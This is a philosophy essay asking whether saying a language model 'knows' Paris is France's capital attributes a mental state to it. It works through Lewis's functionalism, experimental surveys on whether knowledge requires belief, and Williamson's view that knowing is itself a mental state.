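J.J.C. Smart argued in 1959 that sensations are brain processes. He had to explain how people who know nothing about brains can report their sensations, and how they can do so without describing a non-physical quality. His answer, excerpted in MIT's *J.J.C. Smart, "Sensations and brain processes"* (2015), is that a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when he is awake, his eyes are open and there is a well-lit orange in front of him. He doesn't specify what that something is, just as a person who has never heard of doctors can correctly report a doctor's presence by saying "someone is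 in the room".

Smart called this vocabulary topic-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* traces the term to Gilbert Ryle, who applied it to words like "if", "and" and "not". If you overheard only those words, you could not tell whether a conversation was about geology or theology. Smart used the term more narrowly, for words that leave open whether the thing described is physical.

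Smart applied the approach to sensations, and D.M. Armstrong and David Lewis extended it to mental states in general. Armstrong wrote in 1968 that the concept of a mental state is primarily the concept of a state of a person apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour. Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) showed how to define many such states at once, and explained the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests understand the story without being told who X, Y and Z are, because the names stand for whoever played those three parts. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other trio, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

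Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. To define mental words by his method:

1. Collect the platitudes that everyone accepts about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. One might be that people who want to stay dry and believe that it is raining tend to take an umbrella.
2. Join most of them into one long statement, T[t], where t stands for all the mental words in it.
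3. Replace the mental words with variables to get T[x], which contains only words for stimuli, responses, causes and other things we can describe without mental vocabulary.
4. Define the mental states as whatever uniquely fits the statement: t = the x such that T[x].

Belief is defined together with our other mental words, as a single state that relates people to propositions. Lewis proposed that mental words have such definitions as a working hypothesis, which he had not tested.

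If the hypothesis is correct, "believes" can be defined in terms of causes, stimuli and movements, none of which is mental on its own. The rule judges a concept by the parts of its definition, so "believes" and "is in pain" would be no more mental than "knows". Since everything would fail this test, we can't use it to learn anything in particular about knowing.

Williamson can easily avoid this problem, because he expects most philosophically interesting concepts to have no analysis, and he can say the same of "believes". Functionalists who hold the standard view of knowledge can't say this. They might point out that Lewis's definition describes a role and doesn't list conditions joined by "and", so the rule, read literally, doesn't apply to it. But someone could define knowing by its role too, perhaps as the state that facts tend to produce through perception and testimony and that tends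 to make action succeed. The rule then wouldn't apply to "knows" either.

Another reply is that Lewis's ingredients are neutral rather than non-mental. David Rosenthal objected that describing experiences in neutral terms leaves out what is distinctively mental about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that a topic-neutral description can fit something mental as well as something physical, even if it doesn't contain the word "mental". This may allow "believes" to count as mental, but it weakens the argument that "knows" does not. The word "true" is about as topic-neutral as a word can be, since propositions in both geology and theology can be true. If the analysis of a mental state can contain neutral ingredients, the presence of "true" is no longer a reason to call "knows" non-mental.

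A better repair would be to say that a concept is not purely mental if applying it truly to someone requires something outside that person to be the case at the time. Lewis suggests that we might define a sensation of red roughly as the state that something red before one's open eyes is apt to cause. The definition mentions red things, but a person can have the sensation in a dark room with nothing red in it. By contrast, Ada can't know that the tomato in her hand is red unless it is red. The new rule doesn't exclude "believes", but it still excludes "knows" when what is known concerns the outside world.

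Williamson could accept the original rule, but he has no reason to accept the repaired one. He thinks knowing is a mental state that requires the world to be a certain way, so in his view anyone who adopts the new rule is assuming that he is wrong.

### What the argument yields for the Paris sentence

If the traditional analysis of the concept of knowledge is right, "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" does not express a purely mental concept, because it is partly about France. The same is true of "The schoolteacher knows that Paris is the capital of France", so the argument gives no reason to treat the model differently from the teacher. If the analysis is wrong, the argument fails, and whether either sentence expresses a purely mental concept remains open.

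Something that is not purely mental can still be partly mental. For example, a prosecutor who proves murder, in the sense used in the homicide comparison, has proved that the killer intended to kill, although a murder is not a mental event. The argument's first premise includes belief, so anyone who relies on it has to accept that the Paris sentence implies that the model believes that Paris is the capital of France. On the usual understanding of belief, the sentence therefore attributes a mental state to the model, as well as requiring that Paris is in fact the capital.

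The argument that knowledge is not a mental concept does not show that we can say a language model knows things without taking any view about its mind. Its first premise is that knowledge requires belief, so a model without beliefs knows nothing, however accurate its answers. Someone who wants to credit the model with knowledge but not belief has to reject that premise, and the fact that truth is not mental is no reason to reject it.

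## Checking whether knowledge brings belief with it

Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. If they are right, a true knowledge ascription implies that its subject is in a mental state, whether or not "knows" is a purely mental concept. For the running example, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The model knows that Paris is the capital of France.
2. Whoever knows something believes it.
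3. So the model believes that Paris is the capital of France.
4. Believing something is a mental state.
5. So the model is in a mental state.

The fourth step is widely accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind regard belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. The disputed step is the second, which Keith Lehrer named the entailment thesis in 1968. It is weaker than a conjunctive analysis of knowledge, because knowing might require belief without having it as a component. Even Williamson, who rejects conjunctive analyses, accepts the entailment thesis.

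### Why philosophers accept the thesis

Many philosophers find it obvious that knowledge entails belief. If Ada knows that she has hands, it is hard to see how she could fail to believe it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, add that knowledge involves a fit between mind and world, and that if someone doesn't believe a truth, their mind doesn't fit the world in that respect.

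Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, use conversation to argue that knowledge requires belief. If Ada says that the shop is shut, we can challenge her authority to say so by replying "You don't know that", "That isn't true" or "You don't believe that". They explain this by supposing that we should assert only what we know, and that knowing requires both truth and belief. But "You don't believe that" sounds more like an accusation of insincerity, and a separate rule could forbid insincerity. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri think that separate rules would be needlessly complicated.

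People often say "I don't believe it, I know it", which seems to count against the thesis that knowing something involves believing it. Most philosophers now compare this remark to "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it". In both cases the speaker rejects the weaker word because a stronger one applies. Someone who has all of the money still has some of it, and on this view someone who knows something still believes it.

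Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, complain that defenders of the thesis that knowledge requires belief seldom argue for it. They say these defenders usually wait for someone to produce a case of knowledge without belief and then call it unconvincing.

### Radford's student

Colin Radford produced the best-known case in 1966. A student called Jean feels certain that he knows no English history. Someone asks him for dates, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, and he gets many of them right, though he thinks he is guessing. Surprised by his success, he concludes that he knew some English history after all. Radford thought that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but didn't believe it. He later explained why this counted as knowledge by saying "He remembers, so he knows", since Jean had once learned the date and still remembered it.

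Some philosophers replied that Jean doesn't know the date, because he doesn't believe it. David Armstrong suggested in 1969 that such a student might believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she didn't. But his main reply was that the case is too unclear to test a theory, and that we should first use better evidence to work out what knowledge and belief are. Radford answered that perhaps it was a clear case, and that philosophers couldn't see this because they had learned the standard analysis from too few examples.

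Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel point out that even an unclear case can be evidence. Suppose one theory leads us to expect that people like Jean clearly know something but are borderline cases of believing it, and a rival theory does not. If Jean strikes us that way, his case supports the first theory.

### Asking people who are not philosophers

If Radford was right about why philosophers disagreed with him, people without philosophical training should be more willing than philosophers to accept knowledge without belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this by giving five stories to passers-by on the University of Wisconsin's Madison campus. Each person read one story and answered either whether the character knew a fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each question about each story.

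| Character | Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Has memorised the year of Elizabeth's death, panics in the exam and writes "1603", thinking it a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben | Has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet | Affirms, on good evidence, that athletes are as able as her other students, but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
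| Jamie | Has just watched a film in which aliens hatch in taps, and shouts when a friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
| Tim | Has seen many signs of his wife's affair, but insists that she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The differences for Ben and Tim were small enough to be due to chance, but the other three differences were not.

People might have avoided "believes" only because "knows" was the stronger word, as in the remark about the money. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this with a version in which Kate writes the wrong year, 1613, so she can't know it. Only 27% said she believed it, so the explanation seems wrong. But when they asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes. They suspect people took "thought" to mean "guessed", though an opponent can say that people did credit Kate with a belief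 once the question used a more natural word.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also asked forty people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes. They conclude only that Radford's view is not clearly counterintuitive.

Nobody in the main experiment answered both questions, so it could not show that any one person would say Kate knew but didn't believe. Rose and Schaffer therefore put both questions about Kate to 35 people. Eighteen said that she knew but didn't believe, ten that she both knew and believed, four that she only believed, and three that she did neither. Although Rose and Schaffer defend the entailment thesis, this result strengthened the case against it.

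### A dog, a physics student and a cash register

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, added four studies, with cases that included a dog, a student, God and a cash register. The dog, a border collie called Cassie, barks four times when asked what two plus two is. In the dog study, 28% of participants said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but doesn't believe it. The researchers treated anything up to 20% as noise.

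The student, Karen, was taught by her parents that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still accepts this. In her physics exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true, and she gets a perfect score. Of the participants, 46% said that she knows that the Earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. Among those who said that she knows it, 85% denied that she believes it. Buckwalter and colleagues describe the findings for the cases about God and the cash register as comparable.

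The cash register is the closest of these cases to the Paris sentence, but also the hardest to interpret. Someone who says that a cash register knows that two plus two is four may be using "knows" in the information sense, or may only mean that the machine has the answer stored. Nobody expects the machine to have a belief in either case, so the statement would not be evidence about the sense in which a schoolteacher knows that two plus two is four. Buckwalter and his co-authors left the cash register out of their own experiments partly because it is unclear how participants understand such questions about machines.

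Murray and colleagues explain their results with what they call the conviction account, on which belief requires mental assent but knowledge does not. They don't commit to a definition of assent, which might be a feeling of conviction or might involve explicit reflection. Karen has the information about the Earth and can use it in an exam, but she doesn't assent to it. Cassie can bark the right number of times, but few people would suppose that she assents to propositions of arithmetic.

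Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had proposed a different explanation, adapted from Gilbert Ryle. On their account, knowing something is a capacity to use the information to guide action, while believing it requires a fairly consistent tendency to do so. Someone may be able to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Likewise, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, though he tends to forget. Murray and his co-authors argue that this doesn't explain their own results. Cassie does seem to be a problem for the account, since she apparently barks the right number whenever asked, and so has the tendency as well as the capacity.

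### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Rose and Schaffer defend the entailment thesis by distinguishing two senses of "believes". An occurrent belief is a thought that someone is consciously endorsing. A dispositional belief is information that is available for a person's mind to endorse. Most adults know that seven plus five is twelve even when they are asleep, so knowledge can't require occurrent belief. Rose and Schaffer conclude that it requires dispositional belief.

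On this view, Kate believes throughout the exam that Elizabeth died in 1603. The date is in her memory and presumably guides her supposed guess, and she will probably recall it easily once she calms down. Rose and Schaffer argue that she doesn't endorse the date when asked for it because her panic masks her disposition to do so. In the same way, a glass in careful packaging is still fragile even though it does not break when struck.

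They tested this by changing the experiment in several ways. In one version they asked whether Kate still believed the date in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't get at it. Only 9 of 46 people now said that she knew but didn't believe, and 28 said that she did both. This is weak evidence, since anyone who thinks that Kate knows the date because she memorised it will agree that the information is still in her mind.

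Another version is more convincing. Rose and Schaffer added Dave, who had studied with Kate but slept through the exam, and asked whether Dave, while asleep, believed that Elizabeth died in 1603. They then asked about Kate using the ordinary wording. Ten of 53 people said she knew but didn't believe, and 25 said she did both. Reminding people that sleepers have beliefs reduced the share who attributed knowledge without belief from about half to about a fifth.

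Juliet, the prejudiced professor, needs a different reply, since nothing is temporarily blocking her belief. Rose and Schaffer suspected that moral disapproval had affected people's answers, so they replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but follows her Wednesday routine. The number who attributed knowledge without belief fell from 26 of 42 to 12 of 43. But the stories also differ in what each professor affirms. The prejudiced professor affirms the truth, although she acts against it, while the absent-minded one would say it is Saturday even as she correctly follows her Wednesday routine. People may find it easier to credit someone with knowing what she openly affirms.

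### Thin and thick belief

Karen is awake and calm, and she rejects what she wrote in the exam, so the distinction between present and dispositional belief doesn't obviously help with her case. Buckwalter and his co-authors distinguish between thin and thick belief. Someone who thinly believes something represents it as true and stores it as information. Thick belief requires something more, such as being glad that it is true, openly affirming it or acting on it. They hold that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that participants had denied that Karen had thick belief.

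They tested this in two ways. They changed the story for one group, so that Karen tells her friends she can't deny the evidence that the Earth goes round the sun, and Cassie barks answers to help other dogs. Another group read the original story but was asked whether, "at least on some level", the character *thinks* that the statement is true. Each of the two experiments had over 300 participants.

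| Version | Says that the character believes or thinks it | Says that the character knows it, but denies belief |
|---|---|---|
| Karen, original | 11% | 37% |
| Karen, affirms it to friends | 61% | 29% |
| Karen, "at least on some level" | 66% | 12% |
| Cassie, original | 48% | 16% |
| Cassie, helps other dogs | 66% | 16% |
| Cassie, "at least on some level" | 70% | 8% |

When asked the thin question, few people attributed knowledge without belief, and only 7% did so for God. Buckwalter and his co-authors had set 15% as the highest acceptable rate, because in earlier surveys between 10% and 20% of people had been willing to say that someone knew a falsehood.

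People might agree with almost any statement qualified by "at least on some level". To test this, Buckwalter and his co-authors invented Sloan, who has skipped every astronomy class and picks a correct exam answer at random. Only 28% said that Sloan thought, at least on some level, that the answer was right. The phrase does make people more willing to agree, though. When it was also added to the question about whether Karen *knew*, 80% said yes, compared with 47% without it. Even then, only 8% said that she knew but denied that she thought so. This is good evidence that most people expect a knower to have at least a thin belief.

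### What the survey answers can show

All these experiments measure how people use a few English words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* notes that English speakers often say "I believe that" to express either a faith-like conviction or uncertainty. It warns against confusing the mental state with the word "belief" or the concept. A participant who denies that Karen believes that the Earth goes round the sun may mean only that she doesn't hold it as a matter of faith.

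The same caution applies to results that favour the entailment thesis, since surveys are no better at showing that Karen has a belief than at showing that she lacks one. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also mention that non-philosophers sometimes deny that knowledge requires truth, and hardly any philosopher has given up that requirement as a result. Still, the surveys make it hard to defend the entailment thesis just by calling it obvious, at least until its defenders say what they mean by "believes".

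### Whether the replacement is mental

These replies save the entailment thesis by lowering the requirements for believing something. This makes it easier to accept the second step of the argument about the Paris sentence, that whoever knows something believes it, but harder to accept the fourth, that believing is a mental state. The argument works only if "believes" means the same in both steps.

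| What believing requires | Does knowing require it? | Is it mental? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciously endorsing the thought now | No, since sleepers know things | Yes |
| Conviction or mental assent | Doubtful, because of Karen and Kate | Yes |
| Information available to a mind for endorsement | Probably | Yes, since it requires a mind |
| Information represented as true and stored | Very probably | Not obviously |

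Thin belief is the hardest of these to classify. Buckwalter and his co-authors describe it as an attitude of taking something to be true, which sounds mental, but they also say that it requires only representing and storing information. A database of capital cities seems to do that. They suggest that it is odd to say that a very simple computer "believes" what it represents, but much less odd to say that it "on some level thinks" it. Anyone who accepts the second description of the computer can't assume that thin belief is enough for having a mind. A functionalist would want to know what the stored information does, for instance whether it combines with goals and other information to produce behaviour, as beliefs do in people.

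The same problem arises for someone who rejects the entailment thesis and replaces belief with something else. If the replacement is remembering, as in Radford's slogan, then Jean's knowledge still implies a mental state, though not belief. If it is a capacity to produce correct answers, then knowledge implies nothing mental, since a cash register has that capacity for sums. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel describe a capacity to guide action. If acting means pursuing something one wants, then having this capacity requires being able to want things, which is mental. But if any output counts as an action, the capacity need not be mental.

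Pointing out that the fact is stored in the model's numbers, and that the model answers "Paris" when asked, therefore doesn't yet show that the model is in a mental state. That evidence may be enough for knowledge on an undemanding account, but on the same account a database also knows that Paris is the capital of France. To get from the Paris sentence to a mental state by way of belief, the speaker needs a sense of "believes" that applies to Kate even while she is panicking, but not to the database.

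## Deciding whether knowing is itself a mental state

The Paris sentence may attribute a mental state even if it does not attribute a belief. On the knowledge-first view, which Timothy Williamson put forward in a 1995 article and developed in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), knowing is a mental state in its own right, as believing and wanting are. If he is right, anyone who truly says that Kate knows when Elizabeth died has attributed a mental state to Kate, whether or not Kate also has a belief about when Elizabeth died.

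### A state both necessary and sufficient for knowing

Williamson holds that some mental state is both necessary and sufficient for knowing that it is raining. This is stronger than the claim that knowers are always in some mental state, such as believing. Belief is not sufficient for knowing, because people can believe that it is raining when it is dry.

Suppose Ada and Beth are physically identical, and each has read in a reliable atlas that Paris is the capital of France. Beth's world is exactly like Ada's, except that the French parliament moved the capital to Lyon an hour ago. Ada knows that Paris is the capital and Beth doesn't. On the standard view, they are in the same mental state and only their surroundings differ. Williamson holds that their mental states differ, although neither woman could detect the difference. Smith points out in *The Cost of Treating Knowledge as a Mental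 State* that anyone who rejects Williamson's view must at least accept that two people in the same mental states can know different things because they live in different worlds.

Williamson starts from the observation that knowing resembles the examples from which we learn what "mental" means. He thinks it would be strange if fearing were a mental state but regretting were not, or if imagining were one but remembering were not. Regretting and remembering are factive, so being factive doesn't seem to disqualify an attitude. We should therefore presume that knowing is mental until we have a good theoretical reason to think otherwise.

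People differ in how much persuading they need that knowing is a mental state. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls a talk he gave at the University of New Mexico in 1994. One philosophy professor exclaimed that he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right. A professor of English literature seemed to wonder why such an easy question needed a paper. Williamson sympathised with the professor of English, though he accepts that a common-sense view can be wrong.

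The presumption settles little beyond who has to argue first. Knowing is like believing in many ways, but it also depends on the facts, which makes people doubt that it is mental. Williamson therefore considers three possible reasons for denying that it is: that we can't always tell whether we know something, that knowing depends on the outside world, and that knowing explains nothing about behaviour that believing doesn't already explain.

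### Not always knowing one's own mind

The argument from self-knowledge runs as follows:

1. If a state is mental, then anyone who is alert and has the relevant concepts can tell whether they are in it.
2. People can't always tell whether they know something.
3. So knowing is not a mental state.

Williamson accepts the second premise. The citizen who has not heard about Lincoln's assassination can't tell that he has stopped knowing who is President. But Williamson thinks the first premise is false even of ordinary mental states. Someone may feel indifferent about a football match, then realize, when the result disappoints him, that he had been hoping for a different one. Someone who has joined a sect may believe that he believes the world will end next year, until he notices that he is unwilling to cash in his pension. Even pain may be an example, since a person full of self-pity can mistake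 an itch for a pain.

We know some things about our own minds without observing ourselves. Williamson replies that this is also true of knowing. Ada can usually say whether she knows the capital of France without studying her own behaviour, but she would have to study Beth's behaviour to find out whether Beth knows it.

This is a good answer to the argument as stated, but the football fan and the member of the sect can correct their mistakes by learning more about themselves, whereas the citizen needs news from the theatre. An opponent could therefore replace the first premise with the claim that we can discover a person's mental states by investigating that person. Williamson would have to reject this too, on the grounds that even what we believe depends partly on our surroundings.

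His view also offers a reply to a sceptical argument. The sceptic says that Ada could have been in the same mental state even if her belief about Paris had been false, and concludes that she doesn't know it. If knowing is a mental state, Ada would have been in a different state had her belief been false, and the sceptic has shown only that she might not have noticed the difference.

### True belief and the triangle

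If knowing and believing are both mental states, it may seem odd that believing truly is not, because it lies between them. Everyone who knows that it is raining believes it truly, and everyone who believes it truly believes it.

Williamson answers with a comparison from geometry. Being an equilateral triangle entails being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye, which in turn entails being a triangle. The first and last are geometrical properties, but the middle one is not, because whether a triangle has it depends on how good human eyesight is. Similarly, believing truly that it is raining combines a mental state with the weather, and Williamson thinks it is no more a mental state than believing, while Rome burns, that it is raining.

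The comparison shows that Williamson's view is consistent, but not that knowing is like being equilateral rather than like having sides that look equal. He argues that it is like being equilateral partly by citing the long failure to analyse knowing into belief, truth and other conditions. Adam Leite objected in 2005 that a concept can resist analysis even if the condition it picks out is partly non-mental. Smith agrees that arguments against analysing knowledge aren't automatically arguments that it is mental. Someone may doubt that philosophers will ever analyse knowledge, or much else, and still hold that what people know depends on more than their minds.

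Williamson can reply that he never meant the failure of analysis to settle the question by itself. The standard reason for excluding knowing from the mental states is that truth is a non-mental component of it. If knowing has no components, that reason disappears and the initial presumption that knowing is a mental state stands. This reply is fair, but it makes his case depend heavily on that presumption.

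### The most general factive attitude

Williamson thinks a concept can be made clear without an analysis. He describes knowing as the most general factive attitude that is a state, meaning the one a person has whenever they have any such attitude. He compares it to being coloured. Anything coloured has a specific colour, such as red or green, and anyone who knows that it rained knows it in a specific way, perhaps by remembering it or by seeing the puddles. We can understand "knows" without a list of all the ways of knowing, just as we can understand "coloured" without a list of all the colours.

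He makes this more precise by describing a class of verbs, which he calls factive mental state operators. "Knows", "remembers" and "sees" belong to the class when "that" and a sentence follow them. Such a verb meets these conditions:

- It typically takes as its subject a word for something animate.
- It is factive, so "Ada remembers that it rained" logically implies that it rained.
- It stands for a state and not a process. We can say "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes" but not "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes".
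- It attributes an attitude to a proposition, so the subject must grasp that proposition.
- Its meaning is not built up from the meanings of simpler expressions, which excludes "believes truly".

An expression can meet the last condition even if it has more than one word. "She could feel that the bone was broken" means roughly that she knew by touch that the bone was broken, not that she had the ability to feel something. "She felt that the bone was broken" may mean only that she had a hunch, and the bone may not be broken.

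Williamson proposes that "knows" is one of these verbs and follows from all the others. If Ada sees or remembers that it rained, then she knows that it rained. These two principles determine the meaning of "knows" up to logical equivalence. Suppose "schnows" is also one of these verbs and follows from all the others. Then whoever knows something schnows it, and whoever schnows something knows it. The proposal is not an analysis of "knows", since people can think that John knows it is raining without thinking about classes of verbs.

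Some philosophers think a person can see that something is true without knowing it. Suppose Ada is looking at the rain, but a friend has convinced her that she has taken a hallucinogenic drug, so she no longer believes what she sees. It may seem that she sees that it is raining without knowing it. Williamson replies that she sees a situation in which it is raining, but does not see *that* it is raining. We need this distinction in other cases too, so his reply is not ad hoc. For example, someone who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing chess without seeing that she is playing chess.

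### Which conditions matter for a language model

Williamson's condition about animate subjects does not show that "The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" must be false or figurative. He says only that these verbs *typically* take a word for something animate as their subject, which is a remark about grammar and does not establish what sorts of thing can know.

The condition is more useful for distinguishing "knows" from expressions that attribute no attitude. Logins (2021), in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, considers "is right that", which is factive and may have no analysis. He excludes it from the class because people naturally apply it to inanimate things. A report can be right that the use of certain gases has declined, and nobody thinks it has an attitude to the decline. Similarly, if someone who utters the Paris sentence could just as well say "The model is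 right that Paris is the capital of France", they may be praising the model's output and saying nothing about its mind.

The requirement that the subject grasp the proposition is harder for a machine to meet. A camera that records Olga playing chess does not know that she is playing chess, because it has no concept of chess. The float switch likewise has no concept of water, so it can know the water level in the information sense but not in Williamson's.

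Mathematical truths show the same difference. The switch knows all of them in the information sense, and Williamson notes that a similar result would follow if he defined knowing something as the most general mental state that guarantees its truth. Every mental state guarantees that five plus seven is twelve, so anyone with a toothache would know it. He avoids this by requiring an attitude that can never be held toward a false proposition.

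Williamson gives no full test for grasping a proposition, but he says that it requires some minimal ability to deal rationally with the proposition. A program that could only print "Paris" in reply to one fixed question about the capital of France would lack this ability. A language model can usually also say that Lyon is therefore not the capital, or that a traveller who wants to visit the French parliament should go to Paris. Someone who still denies that the model grasps that Paris is the capital of France has to say what else is needed, perhaps consciousness or some contact with cities and governments other than through text.

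### Whether knowing has an inner and an outer part

An opponent might say that even if we can't define knowing, it must consist of something inside the knower and something outside. Williamson's argument against this distinguishes composite conditions from prime ones. A condition is *composite* if it combines an inner condition, which depends only on the subject's internal state, with an outer condition, which depends only on the surroundings. Otherwise it is *prime*.

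One of his examples is about knowing something from what other people say. With the names changed, Carl and Dora both tell Ada that an election was rigged, which it was. She trusts only one of them, only one of them is trustworthy, and she has no other evidence.

| Case | Ada trusts | Trustworthy witness | Does Ada know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carl | Carl | Yes |
| B | Dora | Dora | Yes |
| C | Carl | Dora | No |

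The argument is then:

1. Suppose that knowing this is composite, so that Ada knows exactly when an inner condition N and an outer condition E both hold.
2. Ada knows in case A, so N holds in case A.
3. Ada knows in case B, so E holds in case B.
4. In case C, Ada is internally just as she is in case A, so N holds. Her surroundings are just as they are in case B, so E holds too.
5. So Ada knows in case C, which is false.
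6. So knowing this is prime.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reply that the argument works only against accounts on which the inner and outer parts can vary independently, and many accounts link them. We might say, for example, that Ada trusts someone and that this same person is trustworthy. Nobody fits that description in case C, so this account gives the right answer, and it still mentions something inside Ada and something outside her. Speaks (2004), in *Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states*, asks whether an opponent could divide each instance of a state into an inner and an outer part without dividing every instance in the same way. Williamson concedes that his argument does not refute accounts with linked parts, but he doubts that the inner part of such an account could explain what people do.

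Even if knowing is prime, it might not be mental. Suppose Ada is pointing at a thief. She could be pointing left with the thief on the left, or pointing right with the thief on the right. If we combine her posture from the first case with the thief's position from the second, she isn't pointing at the thief. So pointing at the thief is prime, but it is not a mental state. Williamson's argument works better as a defence of the view that knowing is mental. He uses a similar argument to show that believing that tigers growl is prime, so those who count believing as mental can't exclude knowing just because it has no separate inner part.

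### The burglar who knew about the diamond

Many philosophers think that psychology does not need the concept of knowledge. Stephen Stich wrote in 1978 that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant". If Ada believes there is beer in the fridge and wants some, she will go to the fridge whether or not she knows it is there. Harold Noonan argued in 1993 that if psychological explanations of action never need to mention a state, we have reason not to count it as a psychological state.

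Williamson answers with the example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, although the longer he stays, the more likely he is to be caught. A good explanation for why he stays is that he knew when he went in that there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he had a true belief explains this less well, because he might have believed it after someone told him, falsely, that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably gone home. If he knew there was a diamond in the house, his belief did not depend on such a false premise, so finding nothing under the bed would be less likely to make him give up.

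The argument is about probabilities. Let A be the burglar's searching all night, K his knowing on arrival that there is a diamond, and B his believing this truly without knowing it. Williamson's claim is that

P(A | K) > P(A | B).

In a made-up example, 80% of burglars who know there is a diamond search all night, but only 50% of those who have a true belief that there is one but don't know it do so. Learning that a burglar knew would then make his long search less surprising.

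He gives a similar example of a man who is about to knock on your door when you would rather not answer. If the man knows that you are in, he will probably take offence when you don't answer, but if he only believes it, he is more likely to conclude that he was wrong.

Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge may predict the man's reaction better than true belief does, though they see no way to tell how much better without inventing implausibly exact probabilities. Their main objection is that a true belief that will survive scrutiny predicts it equally well. If the man will still believe that you are in after thinking it over on the doorstep, he will be offended whether or not his belief is knowledge. We can describe this kind of belief without mentioning knowledge, so knowledge is not indispensable. They add that people can also lose knowledge. The man may know that you are in when he arrives,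 then wrongly talk himself out of it when nobody answers.

Magnus and Cohen argue that they can explain the man's anger by what *will* happen to his belief, because the belief survives scrutiny before he gets angry, and whatever makes it durable is already there when he knocks. Logins defends Williamson by suggesting that such substitutes for knowledge match it only when they implicitly refer to it. Williamson's general method for dealing with any substitute that is not equivalent to knowing is to find a case where one is present without the other, then change the story so that the difference affects what the person does.

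Magnus and Cohen seem to be right about any single action. A burglar who dreamed that there was a diamond in the house and is too stubborn to doubt it will also search all night, even though he doesn't know it is there. The best argument for explaining actions by knowledge is that it accounts for many of them without requiring us to define a new kind of belief for each.

Williamson argues for something like this when he discusses opponents who would replace the burglar's knowledge with a complete physical description of the burglar and the house. Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, explains Williamson's answer using two virtues of explanations. An explanation is accurate if it makes the event likely, and general if the event would seldom happen without it. "His chicken was undercooked" is a better explanation of a man's food poisoning than one that adds the beans, beets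 and bacon in the sauce, because he would have been just as ill without them. The full physical description has the same fault, since it includes the neurons that moved the burglar's eyes and the way the diamond bent light. The burglar would have searched all night even if these had been different.

Drayson also reports two objections. Stephen Yablo suggests that explanations in terms of knowledge may be too general to explain much. Bernard Molyneux points out that an explanation that doesn't mention knowledge may lose one virtue but gain another, so Williamson can't infer from the loss alone that we need to mention knowledge. In *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, Molyneux (2007) goes further and argues that mental states that depend on a person's surroundings have no causal effects. He considers people who are internally alike but live in different environments. It is natural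 to think that such people move their bodies in the same way, so the differences in their environments can't affect how they move.

Williamson replies to such worries that we seldom want to explain mere bodily movements. We ask why Napoleon invaded Russia, or why a woman flipped a wasp out of the window. These actions involve Russia and the wasp, so it isn't surprising that good explanations of them include states that do too.

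Knowledge might also explain feelings. Logins argues that even if we could explain every action without knowledge, we would still need it to explain emotions about facts, and reactions such as resentment. For example, Ada can't be glad that her sister passed the exam unless she knows that her sister passed.

None of this would prove that knowing is mental. The fact that a door was locked may be essential to explaining why Ada climbed in through the window, but it is not a state of her mind. Jackson (2009), in *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation*, argues that knowing is composite but still plays a distinctive role in explaining behaviour. If a composite of mind and world can play that role, Williamson's examples answer Noonan's objection without establishing the knowledge-first view.

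### From the content of a belief to the attitude

Williamson answers the objection that knowing depends on the outside world by arguing that believing does too. The best-known argument for this comes from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and comes out of its taps. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "There's water in my flask". The man on Earth has a belief about H2O and his double has one about XYZ, so they believe different things even though they are alike inside (if we ignore the water in their bodies).

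Philosophers call this externalism about content, because what someone believes depends on things outside them. Williamson also proposes externalism about attitudes, the view that the difference between knowing something and merely believing it can be a mental one. He calls externalism about content the first wave of a revolution and his own view the second.

According to Smith, Elizabeth Fricker (2009) argues in *Is knowing a state of mind?* that we can accept the standard arguments about content, deny that knowing is a mental state, and still have a stable position. Smith agrees with her. What Ada believes may depend on the chemistry of her planet, but it doesn't follow that her mind changes when one of her beliefs becomes false.

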